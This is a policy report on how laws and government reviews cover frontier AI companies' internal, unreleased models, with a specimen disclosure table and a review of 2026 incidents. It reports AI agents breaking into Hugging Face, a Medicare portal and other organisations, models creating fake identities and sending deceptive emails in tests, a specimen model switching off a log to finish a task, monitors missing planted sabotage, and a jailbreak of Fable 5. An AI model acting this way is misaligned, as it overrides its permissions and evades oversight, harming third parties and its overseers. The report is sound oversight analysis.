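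A federal law's effect on public awareness would depend on which of the act's provisions it kept. If Congress copied the requirement for transparency reports but not the one for summaries on internal use, and barred states from requiring more, California would stop receiving the summaries, and companies would have to tell officials about a model only when they were about to release it. If Congress required the summaries too, a federal agency would receive them directly, though it might keep them just as secret.

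Without a new law from Congress, the Office can designate federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as California's. A company that follows those rules satisfies the state's incident provisions, even if the rules require it to report only to the federal government. California could then stop receiving incident reports from companies based there. The companies would still owe the Office their internal-use summaries, because a different section of the act requires them.

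## Other disclosure rules and what they should ask for

A disclosure law must specify whether a company has to start disclosing information about a model when it trains the model, when its staff begin using it, or when it offers it to customers. In California, a company reports publicly on a model when it offers the model to others, and sends the state confidential summaries about internal use. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) compared California's rules with those of the European Union and New York and with a federal bill, and found ways for an internal model to escape scrutiny under all four.

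| Rule | What starts the duty | Who receives the information | Does internal use count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Placing a model on the market, or putting an AI system into service | Mainly the EU's AI Office | Probably in most cases, but the exceptions are open to dispute |
| California's SB 53 | Deployment, for public reports; internal use, for risk summaries | The public; the Office of Emergency Services | Yes, mostly in confidence |
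| New York's RAISE Act | As in California, plus registration before a company develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | Yes, mostly in confidence |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill of 2025 | Developing an advanced system | The Department of Energy, on request | On paper, but the bill's ban on non-compliant deployment applies only to release |

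### The European Union

The AI Act separates AI systems, such as a coding agent with its tools, from the general-purpose models inside them. A company can trigger the rules for systems by supplying a system for its "own use". The rules for models, which include the duties on frontier risks, apply only when a company places a model on the market.

Kwon and Casper connect the two through Recital 97, an explanatory note at the start of the Act. Under the recital, a company's own model counts as placed on the market if the company builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Staff usually need tools and access to company servers to get much out of a model, so on this reading the Act would cover most internal models used for substantial work. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research and development, but Kwon and Casper think a company that uses AI to speed up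 development of its commercial models can't claim that exemption.

The text of the Act gives Kwon and Casper's reading less support than they suggest. Recital 97 goes on to exclude a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company whose agent writes training code for the next model could rely on either passage. A regulator might answer that the agent's work is essential to the resulting products. Recitals guide courts but don't bind them, and Kwon and Casper describe key boundaries of the Act as untested.

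The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how companies that sign it will meet the Act's duties. They promise to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including before it reaches the market. But the detailed Model Report, with test results and a description of capabilities, is due only when the company places the model on the market. Until then, officials mainly get a high-level description of the company's procedures and reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days.

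Charnock and colleagues point out that once a model goes on sale, its report must describe how the company has used it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. European officials would then learn something about the internal use of Mythos Preview's successors that California's transparency reports can omit, but only after the company had decided to sell them.

### New York and Illinois

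New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is nearly identical to SB 53 on internal models. Like SB 53, it refers to using a model "extensively internally" without defining the phrase, and it requires the same kind of confidential risk summary. Kwon and Casper describe these summaries as quarterly in both states, but California lets a company choose another reasonable schedule, and New York's similar wording may allow this too. New York requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

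The rules also differ on registration. A regulator normally establishes that it has authority over a company before demanding information. With internal models, the regulator can't yet demand the facts that would establish its authority, such as how much computing a company used in training. This problem is clearest in the federal bill. It would let the Department of Energy ask for a developer's code and model weights, but the department would first have to know which developers to ask. New York at least gets a list of developers, who must renew their registration every two years, but the list doesn't include their models.

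The New York act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. A model that runs in Texas for researchers in San Francisco might not be covered, although it arguably could be if even one New York office used it.

Illinois's SB 315, which is not part of Kwon and Casper's comparison, adds audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists it with the California and New York laws that OpenAI wants Congress to adopt nationally while barring states from making their own rules. An auditor who has seen the evidence behind a company's summary can give officials a second opinion. How much this helps with internal models depends on whether the auditor may examine a model that the company hasn't deployed, and on who may read the findings.

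Another weakness of all these laws is that they are written for models that change in steps. Customers want stable versions, but a company can retrain an internal model every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily through February while connecting it to new tools. By March the system may be much more capable, yet the company need not report anything early if it considers each change immaterial.

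### Four kinds of information

None of the laws specifies what a report on an internal model should contain. Charnock and colleagues offer 15 questions in four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. They wrote the questions for both public documents and confidential reports to regulators.

Outsiders can use information on capabilities to judge how fast internal progress is going and which new dangers to prepare for. The same information can also reveal to competitors that a company has completed a new pretraining run, long before any release. If a company reveals that it has moved much of its computing to internal research, rivals may feel they have to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling regulators how an internal model relates to released ones, then telling the public after a short delay.

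Questions about usage should cover which tasks the model does, how long it works without a person steering it, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. The same model is far more dangerous writing its successor's training code than summarising emails, so a capability score alone can mislead. Competitors may copy a company's working methods from its answers, and the answers may embarrass the company if they show little human oversight. A vaguer public version protects the methods. The regulator would still see the embarrassing answers, and officials have good reason to want them.

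A description of safety mitigations lets experts look for weaknesses in them. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. But a malicious outsider or a misbehaving model could use the same description to avoid detection. Charnock and colleagues therefore distinguish between training methods that shape a model's behaviour and monitors that catch violations. They say companies can usually publish the training methods safely, but should share details of the monitors only with trusted outsiders.

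Governance covers prohibited uses, who has access, and what the company will do if a model misbehaves. Anthropic, for instance, set aside 24 hours to test Mythos Preview's alignment before making it widely available to staff. A company that has to publish its failings may look for them less carefully, and one with poor rules may defend them by pointing to a competitor with worse ones.

For companies unwilling to answer all 15 questions, the paper lists four priorities: which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond; how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models; which safeguards are in place; and what share of changes to the training pipeline humans review. The list is sensible for judging safety but less useful for judging how far ahead a company is. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how many internal models are in use and for how long,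 but ranked those questions lower. Yet outsiders know the length of Anthropic's lead with Mythos Preview only from a date that shows how long the model had been in internal use.

They also prefer a separate periodic report to an extra chapter in system cards. A company that stops releasing its best models would stop writing system cards for them.

### Reporting on automated research

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that opposed SB 53 as a federal standard, wants companies to report on the internal use that could change the pace of progress most. Its framework would give Washington a closer look at AI's part in developing new models, DiMolfetta reported on 26 October in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026). The proposal is timely because a White House task force is considering mandatory reporting. The task force, led by Jay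 Clayton, the director of national intelligence, must send the president its recommendations within 120 days of 4 October, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Clayton has so far talked mainly about incidents.

ARI had already worked out a disclosure scheme of this kind in August, though the October version may differ in detail. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) borrows from the reports that listed American companies file with the financial regulator. Every quarter, a developer would tell the federal government how far it had automated its AI research. If that changed materially between reports, the developer would have to report the change within four business days of discovering it.

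The filings would rely on figures that an examiner can check, especially the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work. Companies could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' work the models had replaced, but only as a supplement. They would also have to report how much of the models' output people review, and whether those people have the time and information to judge it. A reviewer who approves a thousand changes a day presumably doesn't have time to judge them properly.

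ARI defines deployment to include internal use. Its scheme would apply to companies that train a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Unlike SB 53's revenue threshold, this test would cover a rich laboratory that sold nothing.

The US government has already considered requiring reports before release. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed mandatory reports on the development of frontier models, including the results of tests for dangerous abilities, according to Insurance Journal (2024). President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal four months later.

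The public would learn rather little from ARI's filings, which would be confidential apart from summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight, and a periodic government report combining data from all the companies. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* instead presumes that companies should generally disclose progress in automating research to everyone and reserve only particularly sensitive details for the government.

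### A specimen report

The best way to choose between these approaches is line by line, because some facts in a report are much more sensitive than others. The sample report below describes an invented company's internal model, K, at the end of September. It uses most of Charnock and colleagues' questions and adds the dates.

| Line of the report | Who should see it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1. K finished pretraining on 3 July, and staff began using it on 20 July. | Public | Dates don't help anyone steal or copy the model |
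| 2. K is a new, larger model, not a variant of the one on sale. | Government at once; public after 30 days | It alerts rivals to a new training run |
| 3. K scores 7 ECI points above our best released model. | Public | A score reveals progress without revealing the method |
| 4. K finds unknown software flaws far more often than the released model. | Public; full test results for government only | Defenders need the warning, and attackers could use the details |
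| 5. Internal models used 35% of the computing we spend on running models, up from 20% in June. | Government only | Rivals might respond by shifting their own computing |
| 6. K writes code, plans experiments and produces training data. | Public; the specific systems for government only | Companies already describe such uses in general terms |
| 7. K typically works for six hours without human steering. Its longest run lasted four days. | Government; public sees "hours, occasionally days" | Exact figures show how far the company has automated its work |
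| 8. Experts reviewed 40% of K's changes to our training code. | Public | It is a basic measure of human control |
| 9. K had to pass an alignment evaluation before wider internal use, and a second model monitors its actions. | Public | The existence of a safeguard is no guide to evading it |
| 10. The monitor missed 6 of 100 acts of sabotage that we planted, for the reasons attached. | Government only | The reasons are a guide to evading the monitor |
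| 11. About 900 staff can use K, and 30 of them can use a version that refuses nothing. | Public sees 900; government sees both | Thieves could target the smaller group |
| 12. On 14 September K switched off a log to finish a task. We have since closed the gap. | Government at once; public after the repair | Security researchers treat software flaws the same way |

Companies already publish some of this information. For example, OpenAI has described an alignment evaluation required before broader internal use of Astra. This disclosure corresponds to most of line 9.

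A legislator could see from lines 1 and 3 alone that staff had used K for ten weeks and that K was about half a year ahead of the company's released models, at the recent trend of 14 ECI points a year. If K had been on trend and the released model had been new, ten weeks of progress would have produced a gap of less than three points. The legislator might then ask whether K was an unusually large jump or the company had been slow to release.

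A law would have to specify the tests behind lines 3 and 4. Otherwise a company could pick tests its model does well on, or badly on if it wanted regulators to think the model was weak.

### Rivals and thieves

The objection that disclosure helps rivals is strongest for line 5. A jump in internal computing suggests that a company has found something worth automating, and competitors may follow without knowing what it is. Reporting only to the government avoids this problem if officials keep the information secret. Rivals learn less from line 2, and they often hear such things anyway, as OpenAI heard about Claude in 2022. Any delay in publication has to be short for the report to be useful to the public. With a 90-day delay, a report on Mythos Preview would have reached the public well after Anthropic's own system card.

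Theft is a serious danger with or without reports. The FBI has arrested an OpenAI employee and charged him with hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. He has not been convicted. The room was allegedly used to discuss proprietary research and product plans, so a working recorder could have picked up much more than the specimen's public lines contain.

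The confidential lines create a security risk, because a spy could get several companies' explanations of why their monitors fail by breaking into one agency. ARI would require security that matches the sensitivity of the filings and would exempt trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests. Under its scheme, companies would also keep detailed internal records, which the government could examine when a filing raised questions. This might protect the most sensitive details better, since the attachment to line 10 could stay at the company and the report would give only the failure rate.

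Governments have long combined public rules with secret methods. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the US government published the encryption strengths and chip speeds that triggered an export-control review but kept how it assessed the products classified. A disclosure law could likewise list the abilities that require a report without revealing how to test for them.

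### Whether officials can use the reports

Many officials could not make much use of line 10 today. If a monitor catches 94% of sabotage attempts and a model makes ten, each with the same independent chance of escaping notice, at least one would succeed 46% of the time. An agency needs people who routinely make that calculation and ask whether real attempts would resemble the ones planted to test the monitor. Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates frontier models. New York and California would need their own experts or an arrangement to borrow some.

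Even a well-staffed agency would learn little from badly designed forms. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 7,800 filings about AI, of the same type that ARI used as its model for urgent reports. About two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive and avoided bad news. Companies wrote those filings for investors. They have less reason to advertise in a confidential report to a regulator, but just as much reason to reassure. Fixed questions with numerical answers leave less room for reassurance than the free-form summaries of risk that California and New York now request.

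Public lines in a disclosure also make up for some of what officials lack. Researchers outside government can compare dates and scores across companies, notice an odd figure and explain it to a legislator's staff. They can't do this with a file that only a few officials may open. This is the strongest argument for publishing every line that wouldn't help rivals or thieves.

Neither group can tell from a report alone whether it is true. Charnock and colleagues accept this but think companies have little incentive to mislead, because regulators can later hold their published promises against them. That seems optimistic for internal models, where nobody outside the company may ever see the contrary evidence. ARI would penalise knowingly false statements, protect companies that correct honest mistakes, and never punish a company just for making a truthful disclosure. It would also give examiners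 access to the records behind the figures. An examiner who doubted that experts had reviewed 40% of K's changes could then check that figure against the log of changes to the training code.

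## What governments and outside evaluators see before the public does

Officials who can test a model don't have to rely on the company's report about it. Since the summer of 2026, the US government has been able to examine some of the strongest American models before the public could use them, under rules that the White House refuses to publish. Officials may now know much more about AI progress than voters, who have no way to tell how large the difference is.

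Knowledge is also uneven within a government. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a company statement from 30 June, refers to nearly two years of work with US agencies on testing models before release. Yet Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the White House was "scrambling to understand" Mythos Preview's hacking abilities after Anthropic announced the model in April. At the time, a ban prevented government agencies from using Anthropic's products, and the White House was considering ways around it so they could use Mythos.

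### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects military networks, decides which models cross that threshold.

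The second was a voluntary framework. Developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. They could also choose those partners with officials. Under the order, none of this authorises a mandatory licence for releasing AI models.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so officials could have a model well over a month before the general public. But the threshold concerns only hacking. An internal model that could do most of a company's research but hack no better than its predecessor might never meet that threshold, even though it would change the pace of AI progress far more than a model that did.

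The order also lets developers ask the government whether "model(s) under development" meet the threshold. Officials could therefore look at a model while staff were already using it and before anyone had planned a release. However, developers don't have to ask, and the order doesn't specify when they should. The timing in the access clause is counted back from a planned release, so the clause sets no date for a model that a company plans to keep internal.

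The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), written for members of Congress, found other gaps. A major developer could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks. The order didn't define a covered model or specify what resources the agencies would have for technical work such as building the benchmarks.

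### The June interventions

Ten days after signing the order, the administration turned to a much blunter measure, the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The Commerce Department imposed the controls on 12 June. It gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), a court brief by a nonprofit suing the government over the secrecy of its AI rules.

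Anthropic argues that the danger was small. In its own tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and its statement is not an independent record of what CAISI found. If Anthropic's account is right, though, officials misjudged a model that was already on sale and available for the department's experts to test. Early access would not have prevented that mistake unless someone had also compared Fable 5 with older models.

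The public had to piece together the reasons from press reports, a reportedly leaked version of the order and Anthropic's account. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that the department lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards.

Meanwhile, the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. On 25 June Altman told staff in a memo that officials were approving access "customer by customer". The Information reported the memo, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. A source told Gold that OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI confirmed the limited release the next day but said such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best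 tools from users and people defending computer systems.

Different parts of the government intervened in different ways, and AI companies were unsure who was in charge. The public learned that officials considered both companies' models dangerous enough to restrict, but not what standard they had applied.

### A framework for invited companies

The administration finished its framework around the order's 1 August deadline. On 4 August it briefed invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, on the contents and told them it would not publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that policymakers, researchers and allied governments outside the process would have to guess how it worked.

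Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people briefed on the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, and the company must store the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it.

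One reported term would limit employees' access to the model during the 30-day review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took this to mean that a company's staff could lose some use of their best model while the government evaluated it. This would be an unusual restriction on internal deployment, but it would start only when the company submitted the model, perhaps after months of internal use. It would also give the company a reason to submit late or ask for a short review, since every day of restricted access could slow its research.

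The other term concerns timing. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model is a good way to learn what customers will get, but it is a poor guide to what the company's own staff have, because they may already be using that model's successor.

Critics with opposing views on regulation objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, said, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work," as Nolan reports. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who thinks the scheme is too burdensome, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules," according to Fortune (2026).

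Secrecy may also mean the government learns less about the companies it knows least, because a small laboratory is unlikely to volunteer for a review whose conditions it can't read. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones.

### What the refusal revealed

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four federal bodies for the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme. It sued on 1 September. In its brief, the group stresses that the order classified only the benchmarks. It also quotes an unnamed White House official who conceded that the framework was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

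The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, said it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a report by a small outlet on the letter that Protect Democracy posted, describes the accompanying index:

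| Records withheld | Dates | Grounds the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, 7 pages | 31 July 2026 | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and internal deliberation |
| A draft executive order on AI security, 7 pages | 24 May 2026 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages naming partners cleared for early access to a model, 46 pages | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | National security, the same law, and confidential business information |

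The government now says disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless someone classified the framework later or the official was wrong. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds.

The index lists 28 messages about early access that officials sent to AI companies in twelve weeks, so the system had been in regular use since before the framework existed. The first message has the same date as Altman's memo about customer-by-customer approval, which suggests that the message concerned GPT-5.6, although the index doesn't name the model. The record the government offered on the scheme's legal authority is a draft written nine days before Trump signed the order.

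Some of this secrecy may be justified. The partners' names come from companies' confidential customer lists, and publishing them could show thieves where to look for a powerful hacking model. Publishing the benchmarks could help a company train its model to score below the threshold. But these reasons don't seem to justify withholding the entire seven-page framework, which officials have already shown to several companies.

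### Do undisclosed models escape?

The America First Policy Institute argues that the order and the export controls both missed the most capable models. The controls named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so foreign employees who had just lost access to Mythos 5 could have kept using a hypothetical "Mythos 5.5". The institute cites reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June and faced no controls. Under the order, a company could develop dangerous AI hacking abilities without the government knowing. The institute says officials have no view into Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, because it has never released a model.

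It offers three remedies:

1. The agencies could interpret "under development" to mean that a company joining the voluntary scheme gives them access as soon as a model equals or beats its previous best on the classified benchmarks.
2. The president could make that access compulsory.
3. Companies could report regularly, perhaps monthly, on their best undisclosed models, including benchmark scores and the computing power devoted to them. This could be voluntary or compulsory.

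How much each would help depends on how long a company has a model before releasing it. The table applies them to two earlier models and one that a company never releases, assuming the company takes part and allows the full 30 days.

| Model | Staff had it first for | Officials' wait under a 30-day review | Wait with monthly reports | Wait under options 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, until its announcement | 6 weeks | 12 days | Up to a month | Almost none |
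| GPT-4, until its release | About 6 months | About 5 months | Up to a month | Almost none |
| A model never released | Indefinitely | They never see it | Up to a month | Almost none |

The loophole is therefore minor when a company releases a model quickly, but it becomes complete if the company never releases it. For a model like Mythos Preview, a monthly report could arrive later than the existing review.

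The administration seems to have rejected the first option. The institute wanted access as early as possible, and in August officials reportedly asked for models nearly ready for release.

Immediate access would also be hard to administer. A company can't tell whether a model has crossed a classified threshold unless the government shares its tests or runs them on each candidate. A model in training may beat its previous best every week, so a company might have to give the government a new version each time. Officials could set a minimum improvement, but a company could stop just short of it, and the institute wants a threshold that companies can't game.

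A quick test could also underestimate an early version, which may lack the tools and post-training that bring out its abilities. Company engineers would have to take time from their own work to help with the evaluation. If the reported limit on staff access applied from the first day of internal use, few companies would volunteer. The second option wouldn't depend on volunteers, but the institute doesn't name the legal power the president would use.

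Several government agencies could test or use an internal model. The NSA could measure its hacking ability and use it to look for flaws in military systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could do the same for civilian agencies. The Treasury leads GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse announced in July that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. CAISI has tested models before release. Anthropic has promised government evaluators staff and computing power, which would address some of the practical difficulty but make the evaluators more dependent on the company they are evaluating.

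None of these bodies is well placed to judge what an internal model means for jobs or for the pace of AI research. The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It spies on foreign computer networks and gains from a hacking model that nobody else knows about, so it has less reason than CAISI to tell the public. Collecting models or sensitive details about them in one place would also make federal systems a more attractive target, a danger the Congressional Research Service raises about the existing order.

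Monthly reporting is the best starting point. It covers companies that never release anything, and it costs much less than testing every version. Officials could then ask for access to a model when a report showed a large jump in its abilities. The institute objects that reports let officials know about a dangerous ability without helping them defend against it, which is a serious problem if a foreign power steals the model. This objection is a reason to add access for the few models that need it.

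### Testers in Britain and America

Government testers can also inform the public, as the UK AI Security Institute did with its hacking results for Mythos Preview. According to Nolan, the institute reported in August that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its July tests, including creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The institute said the actions came from a few connected behaviours, and that it had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key safeguards. Ordinary customers could not have discovered this about Mythos 5, because only selected partners had access to it.

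American testing has been less open. Under earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include all frontier companies. The British and American bodies can examine similar models, but how much the public learns depends on the terms of their access.

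Test results also depend on how long testers have access to a model. The order sets a maximum of 30 days, and Anthropic didn't specify a number of days when it promised "expanded early access" in June. Shorter access mostly means fewer attempts. If a model succeeds at a simulated attack a fifth of the time, an evaluator with time for ten attempts has an 11% chance of seeing no successes. With fifty attempts, the chance is about one in 70,000. A hurried test is therefore more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to falsely indicate one, and officials who rely on it will tend to underestimate the model.

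### Evaluators inside the companies

Testers who arrive shortly before release can't see how a company uses its models in the preceding months, but embedded evaluators could. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting them, and Altman backed the idea. By November, OpenAI had announced the first phase of its own programme, with METR and three other organisations. A METR researcher with such access had already found new weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring.

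An evaluator working inside a company could learn about a new model at about the same time as the company's staff. The federal framework doesn't offer access that early. But OpenAI's assessors are there to check safety, and they may learn a great deal about an unreleased model's capabilities without being responsible for telling anyone. Any benefit to the public will depend on contract details, such as which models the assessors can use, whether the company can delay or veto publication, and whether it can end the arrangement after a critical report.

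Six companies have signed the White House accord of 29 September, a one-page document. They promise to monitor models for dangerous behaviour, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an external auditor, and have an independent board committee review the results, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The commitment covers training as well as deployment, so it should extend to models that the public can't use.

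CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date. The auditor would therefore begin work before the standards are due.

Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. The law firm says the board committee reviews the audit reports and enforces any repairs, but doesn't mention publishing the reports or sending them to officials. The auditor checks whether controls work, so a company could pass with a model far ahead of anything on sale, and neither the government nor the public would learn about that from the audit.

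### What official secrecy costs

Early access is valuable even if the public never hears about it. A bank that repairs a flaw before criminals find it protects customers who didn't know they were at risk. For decisions about military networks or urgent software repairs, it may be enough for the right officials to know.

People outside the arrangement also have decisions to make. Protect Democracy told the court that California's legislature was about to vote on AI standards without seeing the federal framework. Allied governments didn't know whether they could qualify as trusted partners. Members of Congress can't judge whether voluntary review is working if they don't know what it tests or what it has found. Nolan reports that Rep. Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put frontier AI oversight under civilian leadership, has argued that the work belongs in an agency "where it can be seen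 and questioned".

Secrecy also makes a completed review uninformative. Suppose one model in five has a dangerous ability, and the government never objects to the others. If a thorough review catches 90% of the dangerous models, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being dangerous. If a cursory review catches 30%, the chance is about 15%. A customer who hears only that GPT-6 Astra went through government review can't tell whether the review was thorough or cursory.

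A government that knows a fear is exaggerated can't easily calm it either. Eisenhower had evidence against the missile gap but could not cite his spy flights, and many voters continued to believe in it. The White House took a similar position on 3 December when, according to CNA, it repeated its assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The assessment may well be true, but people who distrust the administration have little reason to accept it without the evidence, and even those who accept it can't tell how long it will remain true as models improve.

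The government could correct much of this while keeping its tests and its partners' names secret. For each model it reviews, it could publish the date it received access, the length of the review, the kinds of ability it tested and a brief result. It could delay any detail that would expose an unfixed flaw. If a company decided not to release a model, this entry might be the first official notice that the model existed.

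## Incidents that brought internal models to light

The public learned of one unreleased OpenAI model because it had attacked another company. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI admitted the agents were its own. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a more capable model that OpenAI did not name.

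OpenAI (2026) at first called this model "pre-release", which made it sound like the next product. A week later, it said that the model was a research prototype, never intended for the public, and that staff had since deactivated it. In August, according to CyberScoop, OpenAI added that the prototype was about the size of Sol, that it had been trained for persistence and teamwork among agents, and that only a few employees had used it.

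### Four cases and their dates

In at least three other cases in 2026, companies' models entered outside organisations' systems without permission during tests. The dates of the breach of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, come mainly from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges these in a timeline. For the other cases, outsiders depend largely on the companies' own accounts, including OpenAI's technical report on Hugging Face and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

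| Case | Breach | Company knew | Victim or government told | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face had noticed by 16 July; OpenAI told it on 20 July | 16 July of the attack, 21 July of OpenAI's role |
| OpenAI agent in a Medicare data portal | 19 June | August, by the 12th | 10 September | 24 September |
| Anthropic's models at three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though one could not be reached | 30 July |
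| Google's Gemini at three companies | May | Late July at the latest | No date given | 18 September |

Anthropic and Google give only the month of their earliest breaches, so the delays in those cases are ranges.

| Case | Days from breach to discovery | Days from discovery to telling the victim | Days from breach to public disclosure | Was the model released? | Who told the public first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
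| Hugging Face | 9 | 0 | 5 for the attack, 10 for OpenAI's role | One never released; GPT-5.6 Sol on sale by August | Hugging Face |
| Medicare | 43–54 | 29–40 | 97 | Unreleased | Australia's prime minister |
| Anthropic | 85–114 | 3 | 91–120 | One unreleased; Mythos 5 in limited release from June; Opus 4.7 a commercial model | Anthropic |
| Google | About 50–90 | Unknown | 110–140 | Unknown, because Google did not name the version | The Wall Street Journal |

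Only Anthropic disclosed its case before someone else did. Google confirmed its case after a newspaper report (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Google saw no need to announce it because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

OpenAI waited at least 29 days to tell Australia, and the government was then slow to notice the message and pass it on. OpenAI had emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the flaw, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email, the institute only after a minister's adviser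 asked whether anyone had involved it. The institute was best placed to judge what the email revealed about an unreleased model, but it was among the last to know because the agency had treated the email as a report of a software flaw to repair.

### What outsiders learned

The attack on Hugging Face showed outsiders that a company can know surprisingly little about its own model. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its own role three days later, when it asked for help with what it believed was a separate problem. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs that exchange. OpenAI's monitoring had raised alarms on 27 June and 5 July, but after the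 June alert, the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

This weakens every disclosure scheme that relies on companies to report what they know. If OpenAI had sent California a summary of its internal risks on 14 July, the summary could have been honest and still missed an attack that had just ended.

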